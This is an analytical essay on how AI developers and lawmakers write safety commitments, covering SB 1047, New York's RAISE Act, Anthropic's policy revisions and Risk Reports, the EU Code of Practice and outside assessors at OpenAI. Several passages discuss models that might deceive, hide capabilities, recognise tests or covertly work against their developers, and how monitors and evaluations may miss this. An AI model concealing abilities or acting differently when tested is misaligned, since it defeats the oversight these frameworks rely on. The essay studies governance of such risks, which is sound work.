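Industry groups also preferred precision, but for a different reason than safety advocates, who worried that outsiders could not tell when a company had broken a vague duty. The industry groups complained that companies could not tell what a vague duty required of them, and that it is unfair to punish someone for breaking a rule they could not have understood beforehand.

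The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". It listed three kinds of critical harm and then added a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

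The bill also contained much more precise duties. It required each developer to write a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and to hire an outside auditor every year. The general ban would have applied as well, so a company could have followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law.

*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document favourable to the bill, defends "unreasonable risk" as "an extremely common legal standard". It circularly defines the phrase as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. A stronger argument is that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and people cope with that requirement. But drivers and doctors can look to settled customs and many past cases, while AI developers have very little of either to help them judge how much risk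 of a biological attack is reasonable. The bill gave some guidance by listing four factors relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its protocol compared with those of similar developers.

New York's RAISE Act, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained a similar ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also left "unreasonable risk" undefined. NetChoice, a technology industry group, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) complained of liability for "vague, unpredictable, and undefined misuses" and singled out "unreasonable risk" along with phrases such as "reasonable protections". The AI Alliance's *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act*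 made a similar complaint about the required safety protocol, which it said came "without clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations".

A clearer ban would probably not have satisfied NetChoice, which also objected in principle to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse. Still, the wording was open to more than one reading. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* says the ban applies when a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk. The sentence containing the ban does not mention tests, so a court might have disregarded them and judged the risk for itself.

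Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending bill, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and requires large developers to publish their own framework and comply with it. The table shows how the central duty changed.

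| Text | Central duty | Harms covered | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Three listed kinds, plus "other grave harms" of similar severity | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Two listed kinds | $10 million, then $30 million |
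| RAISE Act, amending bill | Publish a framework and comply with it | Three listed kinds | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the amending bill, the state can seek these penalties from a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The list does not include releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The bill also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk tied to three listed kinds of model behaviour, so it imposes no general duty to address dangers that nobody foresaw.

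This largely answers the fair-notice objection, because a company can hardly claim not to understand a document it wrote. But any duty to act on unlisted dangers now has to come from the developer's own framework. A company risks a fine for breaking a catch-all clause only if it includes one, so a cautious lawyer might well advise leaving it out.

### Ambiguous triggers and selective tests

The main difficulty with this view is that a precise trigger may be much less precise than it looks. Karnofsky's example depends on whether a novice with a model's help would succeed in a real attack. Nobody can run that experiment, so he describes several substitutes. Researchers could ask novices to do similar lab work with a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They could have a human expert play a future model over Slack to learn where advice helps most, then build quicker tests from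 the transcripts. Or they could ask the model questions about biology, which is roughly what most developers were doing in 2024. Each substitute is cheaper than the one before it, but further from the event the trigger describes.

A developer that chooses its own substitute can choose a convenient one. It can also influence the result less obviously through how thoroughly it tests, because a model that seems harmless in one test may show the dangerous ability with different prompts, further training or better tools. A half-hearted test therefore tends to favour release. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised the answers.

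The wording of a trigger can also be disputed. Karnofsky left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, and critics and OpenAI later disagreed about what a listed trigger required for the company's GPT-5.3-Codex model. The required response can be vague as well. Google DeepMind's first framework named its capability thresholds but, as Karnofsky noted, left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each threshold required.

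Scott and Triantis point out that even if a contract calls for a part exactly 0.0025 inches wide, the judge hears experts testify about its width and lawyers attack their testimony, rather than measuring the part. Precision narrows the range of relevant evidence, but somebody still has to produce that evidence and somebody else has to be able to challenge it.

Supporters of precise triggers reply that a model that fails the quick tests is probably far from the threshold, because those tests are easier than the real task. A developer can also leave a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. It can give skilled researchers time to get the best performance out of the model. To check the safeguards, it can ask an outside team to attack them and certify them only if the attack fails. Karnofsky thought success in the longer run would probably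 depend on qualified external auditors and regulation.

The buffer deals with honest mistakes, but a wider buffer means more false alarms. METR warned in 2023 that the science of evaluation was too young to guarantee tests that catch real dangers without constantly raising false alarms. A buffer does much less to stop a developer from picking its tests to get the result it wants. Preventing that takes an auditor with enough access to run different tests. The supporters' best argument here is that a developer free to choose its tests can abuse a catch-all clause at least as easily, while a published threshold lets critics argue about whether a particular test was good enough.

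Without a written trigger, a company can also continue past warning signs without openly dropping a commitment. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if AI showed "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior", among other signs. The post argues that models have since done all of those things or come close, so companies should now pause. "What looks like" is not precise, and a company might have dropped the commitment before it applied, but it would have had to do so openly.

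Precise triggers do not help with a danger that is missing from the list. Karnofsky conceded that risks nobody had thought of might matter more than the listed ones, and that commitments of this kind suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He answered that different dangers often call for the same protections. If a company secures its models against theft because of biological weapons, thieves cannot use them for some unforeseen purpose either. This works only if a listed trigger has already led the company to put the protection in place, and if that protection also stops the new danger.

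## The case for relying on general duties

Supporters of general duties think the danger missing from the list matters most, because nobody will have prepared for it. They want a developer to promise to keep risk acceptable and to defend its decisions with whatever evidence exists at the time. Karnofsky moved towards this view after he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy.

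### Dangers nobody can list in advance

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then make the model safe. This goes further than admitting that its list of dangers is incomplete, because the company did not know exactly how it would recognise or respond to the dangers already on the list.

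Anthropic therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and lets them choose the evidence. Karnofsky compares this to US drug regulation, where a company must cover certain topics but has some freedom in how it makes its case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a danger that nobody has designed a test for still counts against it. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

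Anthropic has repeatedly found problems with its own triggers. The changelog to its policy records that the first version required stricter safeguards once a model showed some ability to replicate and adapt on its own. A year later, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not call for those safeguards, and reduced the trigger to a checkpoint for further testing. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has since revised that definition twice and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Until each correction, the company was working to a trigger that it later judged to be wrong, though a supporter of precise triggers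 could answer that a list ought to improve through public corrections like these.

A more fundamental criticism comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. The paper compares developing AI to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and allows for the ones they still can't detect. The paper found that most frameworks attempted to avoid detectable dangers but largely ignored undetectable ones.

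Collman and colleagues' best example is Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework. The company worked out the main "foreseeable paths" to severe harm and set its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. They doubt that such a minimum exists. A model might help create an engineered pathogen because it has extensive practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. Any one of these might be enough, so a threshold for biological knowledge could miss a model that relies on planning.

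They also point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together. A model that has crossed a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one, and safeguards built for the first may not work on the second. This weakens Karnofsky's earlier reply that the same protections often cover several dangers. A filter for questions about pathogens, for example, does not protect against dangers unrelated to biology.

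Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks that developers have since revised, including a 2023 version of OpenAI's. They also believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, which many developers dispute. But their criticism of lists requires only that some serious dangers are hard to foresee, which Karnofsky had already conceded while defending if-then commitments.

### What it costs to declare a threshold crossed

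Precise triggers can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Anthropic's old policy was widely understood to require protection against state-backed attackers once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of doing so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls the highest level of security for models "currently not possible".

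Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have been extremely expensive. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI describes the same incentive and adds that it could mislead the public about the risk.

Suppose a purely self-interested company would lose *C* by declaring that its model had crossed a threshold, and would lose *L* by staying silent if the model really had crossed it. If the company puts the probability of a crossing at *p*, it declares only when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The company therefore needs to see more than a 10% chance of a crossing before it declares if *C* is a tenth of *L*, and more than a 90% chance if *C* is nine-tenths of *L*.

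Companies usually have to make these decisions without clear evidence. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

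Anthropic had adopted its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for proof, and it says the burden was reasonable. This fits the calculation, since the company acted on weak evidence when the burden of acting was manageable. A more recent case also fits. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Nine months earlier, it had removed the commitment under which such an announcement could have led to a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must report, keep logs and do security research once it meets the threshold, but it must delay only in the scenarios that depend on competitors.

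This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had other reasons to make the announcement. A company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding risks, and rapid progress appeals to investors. Denying the acceleration would also have been awkward, because five days earlier METR had published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

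The incentive argument also supports general duties less than it first appears to, because *C*, the cost of what happens after the declaration, can be high whether the trigger is precise or vague. A company that had promised to stop whenever risk was "unacceptable" would have just as much reason to avoid calling a risk unacceptable, and the word's vagueness would make that easier. So the argument mainly supports milder consequences.

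Supporters of general duties can reply that a capability threshold may force a company into a ruinous pause over a model it honestly considers safe, and the company will naturally look for a way to avoid it. A general duty would require a pause only if the company thought the danger was real. That should make honest people less tempted to distort evaluation results, but it makes it even easier for a dishonest company to avoid a pause.

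### Obeying the letter

A third complaint about precise rules is that people can satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. Karnofsky thinks this is especially likely when the staff who must carry out a safeguard consider it unreasonable. His main example of distorted priorities is Anthropic's security work. The company's policy emphasised preventing model theft, so it put much of its effort into a few measures, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a fairly good bet, but worries that the company neglected less glamorous security work that would have protected it against many more kinds of attack.

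A developer that writes its own rules can make them easy to obey. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safeguards so they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

But precise requirements can work well. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers against dangerous use. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company's models would have been easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate, and a published goal gave them a reason to. He still wanted the company to have targets, and concluded that they should be ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial.

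John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, makes the more general case for principles in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002). He argues that principles tend to give more certainty than precise rules when conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake. For simple, stable conduct that involves no huge economic interests, such as keeping to a speed limit, he agrees with the common assumption that precise rules make the law more predictable.

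Tax law shows how this can happen. A legislature bans a particular way of avoiding tax, and advisers design a transaction that falls just outside the ban. The legislature adds another rule, and the advisers find another gap. Each rule may be clear, but after enough rounds it is hard to predict how the rules fit together. A principle of disregarding transactions designed mainly to avoid tax also covers schemes that nobody has invented yet.

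Braithwaite would keep rules. He thinks the law is even more certain when non-binding rules are combined with binding principles. The rules then describe the usual way to comply, but a company that has violated a principle cannot defend itself by pointing to a rule. Drawing partly on his research on nursing-home inspectors, he argues that certainty increases further if regulators and companies keep discussing how the principles apply until they broadly agree on what is expected.

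AI development is complex, fast-moving and extremely lucrative, so it easily meets Braithwaite's conditions for preferring principles. But it doesn't yet have the shared understanding that he thinks makes principles work best. Anthropic comes close to admitting this when it warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. In Version 3.4, Anthropic commits itself to particular protections and only recommends the general standard of having a strong argument for safety. Someone persuaded by Braithwaite would do the reverse, making the general standard binding and treating the particular protections as guidance on how to meet it.

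### Flexible judgement and the duty to stop

These arguments are about how a company should judge risk. Whether it must stop once it judges the risk unacceptable is a separate choice, and Anthropic's history shows that a company can change one policy without changing the other. From October 2024, Anthropic judged its models by an open-ended argument but still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and kept the open-ended argument.

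That promise had always been weaker than it looked. GovAI points to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed it when a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic said publicly that it dropped the promise because of competition. Karnofsky adds that pausing alone might make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone could sometimes be right, but has very little confidence that anyone can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing in them.

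This extends the argument about unforeseeable dangers from the tests to the response. It is a good reason not to write a precise trigger for a pause, but a weaker objection to a catch-all clause, which doesn't require anybody to describe the circumstances in advance. Karnofsky's real objection to such a clause is that continuing development may be better for the world even when the risk is unacceptable, if less careful companies would continue anyway. People who reject that claim can accept everything he says about flexible judgement and still want a firm duty to stop.

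GovAI researchers broadly accept this argument. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and preferred that it openly drop the promise to pause rather than keep it and then use the footnote. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

Collman and colleagues want companies to judge the total risk and stop when it is too high. They propose that each company publish an estimate of that total, including dangers it cannot yet describe, along with how reliable its safeguards are, how much remaining risk it will accept and how it arrived at the figures. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. Such a limit would clearly define "unacceptable" without requiring a full list of dangers.

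The estimate is the weak point, because nobody has much evidence about how likely an undescribed danger is. Two honest teams could produce very different numbers, and a company that wanted to continue could choose a low one. Collman and colleagues reply that critics can at least attack a published number, whereas companies now leave out the risks they can't measure.

### The company as its own judge

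The main objection to general duties is that whoever applies them has a stake in the conclusion. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. GovAI notes that the company also sets its own goals and decides what to redact. Collman and colleagues argue that competition pushes every developer to avoid an honest accounting of risk. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, and that a company with the freedom to do the right thing can also use it to do nothing.

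His answer is that published reasoning creates pressure of its own, because outsiders can compare one company's reports with another's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, divides the argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore challenge a particular claim instead of the company's general attitude. But the claims use words like "low" and "somewhat likely", so two readers could disagree about whether such a claim is true and neither could show that the other is wrong.

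Karnofsky also expects companies to be more honest when an alarming conclusion does not force them to stop. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if rival models are just as dangerous. GovAI welcomes the reports, but doubts that a report admitting unacceptable risk would provoke as strong a public reaction as a broken promise to pause.

A more direct remedy is to let third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, which Anthropic says would probably be the best arrangement. For now it requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. Karnofsky warns that suitable reviewers may be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations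 and could become major donors to them.

METR's review of Anthropic's rate of progress suggests that outsiders can examine an open-ended question if they have enough access. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic chose to give access in both cases, and neither arrangement lets the outsiders stop a release.

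Supporters can also point out that a company sometimes holds back without a firm duty. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so its executives did not have to choose between caution and the share price.

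## The case that a general duty can be made checkable

Anthropic's pause in November was voluntary, and a less careful company could have skipped it without breaking any promise. People who hold the third main view want to close that gap without going back to a list. They would keep a catch-all duty that covers any unacceptable risk, but specify how the developer must carry it out. The developer would have to make its decisions at set times, record them in writing under a named person, and show its reasoning to a party it does not control.

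Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach in law. They think regulators should begin with high-level principles, make a few requirements specific straight away, and watch closely how developers comply. Regulators should also urgently build their own capacity, and the requirements should probably become more rule-like over time. The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Three favour an open duty: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. Another, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, is why they recommend close oversight. They also assume that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty, and concede that anyone who rejects the assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

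The remaining two assumptions are in tension. Regulators are assumed to have limited expertise and information, yet to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both are plausible for large failures, because a regulator who couldn't design a good test for a dangerous model may still notice that a company never ran one. They are less plausible together for subtle failures, where the regulator needs to see nearly everything the company saw. A voluntary framework may have no regulator, in which case the developer has to arrange its own scrutiny.

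### Six ways to pin down an open duty

The basic method is to require a written risk decision for every major training run or release, stating which dangers the company considered, what it concluded and why. The training run or release itself triggers this duty, whereas the invented clause applied only once somebody formed a belief. Anyone who knows when a model came out can ask for a document with an earlier date. Training runs are harder to check, because companies seldom announce them and an auditor would need a complete list from the company. The date also doesn't show whether the executives reasoned their way to the decision or justified it afterwards.

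Naming a decision-maker gives the board, a journalist or a court someone to question. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and approves relevant development and deployment decisions. An outsider can verify that this person exists and signed the approvals. But being named does not make the officer independent, and an officer who misinterprets the policy can repeat the mistake when approving decisions under it.

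A numerical risk limit, which Collman and colleagues also want, replaces the word "unacceptable". Suppose a company promises to keep the chance that a release leads to catastrophe below 1%, a generous limit used here to simplify the arithmetic. It estimates 0.2% for biological weapons, 0.3% for cyberattacks and 0.1% for loss of control. The combined probability of these three is at most their sum, 0.6%, so the company can show that it is under the limit if it can justify an estimate below 0.4% for all other dangers combined. If it ignores unlisted dangers, an auditor can see that the sum has no estimate for them. The auditor can also check that the company set the limit before making the estimates and that the total is below it.

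It is much harder to establish whether the estimates are right. If every release carried the same probability *p* of catastrophe, a developer would get through *n* releases unharmed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer would therefore need about 300 safe releases to support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. No developer will have such a record in time for it to be useful, and successive models differ too much to count as repeats, so the reliability of an estimate depends on the argument behind it.

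A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which cannot proceed until its argument succeeds. For dangers nobody has listed, the developer has to argue that it searched for them well enough, and a critic can challenge that claim like any other. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports each claim. The reviewer still has to trust that the developer did not leave out unfavorable results, and somebody has to decide how strong a "strong argument" must be.

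All these documents come from the company's leadership, so protected internal reporting helps when an engineer sees a danger that the executives would rather not discuss. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Outsiders can verify that the channel exists, but not how well it works, because Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious breach but does not have to. Because the channel is for breaches of the policy, a worried engineer whose company has broken no rule might not think to use it. This is another reason to have a general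 duty that the company can breach.

External review is the only one of these devices in which someone other than the developer examines the judgement itself. What the reviewer can verify depends almost entirely on the terms of the review, and outsiders can now examine two developers' terms in some detail.

### Who writes and checks Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and this feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive that decision, the report and the internal feedback.

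If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead largely because rivals would create most of that risk anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report as well as the two executives. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' in the report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. A second approval makes sense because a company in a race would find this argument very tempting. But Anthropic decides whether the argument played "a major role", and therefore whether these extra requirements apply.

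In each report, Anthropic assesses specific threats and the overall risk, and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. The duty therefore extends to unfamiliar dangers, which belong in the overall assessment as much as familiar ones. Because risks are weighed against benefits, no level of risk is too high in itself. Anthropic also publishes separate analyses of some much more capable models between reports, and each report reviews certain past decisions to deploy models internally. The policy doesn't require a written decision before a training run begins.

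The annual compliance review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the internal feedback reached the chief executive but would have no mandate to say that the chief executive was wrong to dismiss it.

Full external review covers both the substance of a report and whether its redactions were reasonable. It is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it or when a report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted. A report counts as heavily redacted if the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and could object if they disagreed. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to see it.

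One weakness is that executives approve the report before reviewers comment on it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing this review before the board and the Trust do theirs.

### The August 2026 report and its reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The part on misaligned AI describes specific pathways to catastrophe and assesses the risk of each. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is the seventh of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument, so the company treats the completeness of its list of pathways as something it has to defend. That defense takes about two pages, compared with nine for the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities.

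This claim also applies only to misalignment, so even if it is true, Anthropic could have missed a different kind of catastrophe. The report's main threats are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not among them, though he understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own.

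An outside reviewer can catch this kind of omission. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the February report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. A compliance review would not have found this gap, because Anthropic could have followed every procedure and still overlooked it. METR published two versions of the review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

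In the August report, Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When tests stop distinguishing between models, the conclusion depends more on judgement, so it matters more who else sees the reasoning.

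METR reviewed two parts of this report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the part on automated research, METR also saw extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

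The public could not easily have learned this from Anthropic's own text. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both versions may have been honest, but only the private one showed how close the estimate was to two.

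A doubling in the pace of AI progress is also part of the test for a "highly capable" model, so Anthropic's policy did not require a full external review as long as the company judged itself below that threshold. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust could have requested one and had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed, and Anthropic announced the same within days. Anthropic's next report is due by mid-February 2027 and should require a full external review if the company redacts it heavily.

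Even a well-informed reviewer may struggle to convince others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a respectable reason for the redactions, which was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, but they are trusting METR, which has less reason than Anthropic to want a reassuring answer.

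### How the EU Code joins a general duty to a list

The European Union has built a more complete version of this design, which includes a regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The term covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model falls under this duty if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty is a legal catch-all, and on its own it would be about as hard to check as any other.

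The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the duty into steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must also list other possible risks under the Act's broad headings, using sources such as research, past incidents, experience with similar models and information from the Commission's AI Office. It must then analyse where each of these risks would come from and how it would behave, and identify those that count as systemic.

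Each risk found this way then goes through the same procedure as the four named ones, except that the developer may use other criteria if the measurable capability tiers required for the named risks don't fit. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether the risks are acceptable, individually and overall, and may proceed only if they are. If they are not, it must first take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

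The invented clause also used the phrase "appropriate measures", but here the surrounding steps leave records. The developer sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model. In the report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Commission can demand further documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. A regulator reading the report can see whether the developer looked for unknown dangers, though it may not know which ones the developer missed. This is an improvement, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained no commitment to search for unknown risks.

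The Code still leaves the most important choice to developers, who propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge those criteria, but the Code gives no number to judge them against. Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The Code only loosely defines how much access those evaluators should get. The public sees much less than the regulator, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

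### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to give outsiders more access to the evidence. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

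Apollo's work is close to an outside test of a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a team of six will spend four months examining whether models might covertly work against their developers. The team will examine four claims, each specific enough to be found false: that training did not encourage this behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

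METR's assignment comes closest to a search for unlisted dangers. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked more like contract work than assessment.

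Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They will see some models' raw reasoning, many records of past training and test runs, and safety case documentation. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if the most dangerous model is unreleased.

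Two of the terms partly make up for this. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Companies can usually refuse access quietly, so letting the assessor publish each refusal gives them a reason to refuse less often. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

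Critics focused on access to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

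These restrictions matter a great deal for a catch-all clause, because staff and their messages may be the only evidence that executives ignored an unfamiliar danger. The announced assessments concern models, tests and monitors. They may well find a danger that OpenAI missed, but none of them covers how OpenAI's leaders respond when someone reports one.

### Rewriting the clause in stages

The table builds on a bare promise in stages, first filling in the six parts of a duty and then adding a reviewer. The time limits are only examples.

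| Stage | Part of the duty supplied | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | We will act if risk appears unacceptable. |
| 1 | What sets it off | Before every major training run and release, and within seven days of a staff report of serious danger, we will decide whether the total risk is acceptable. |
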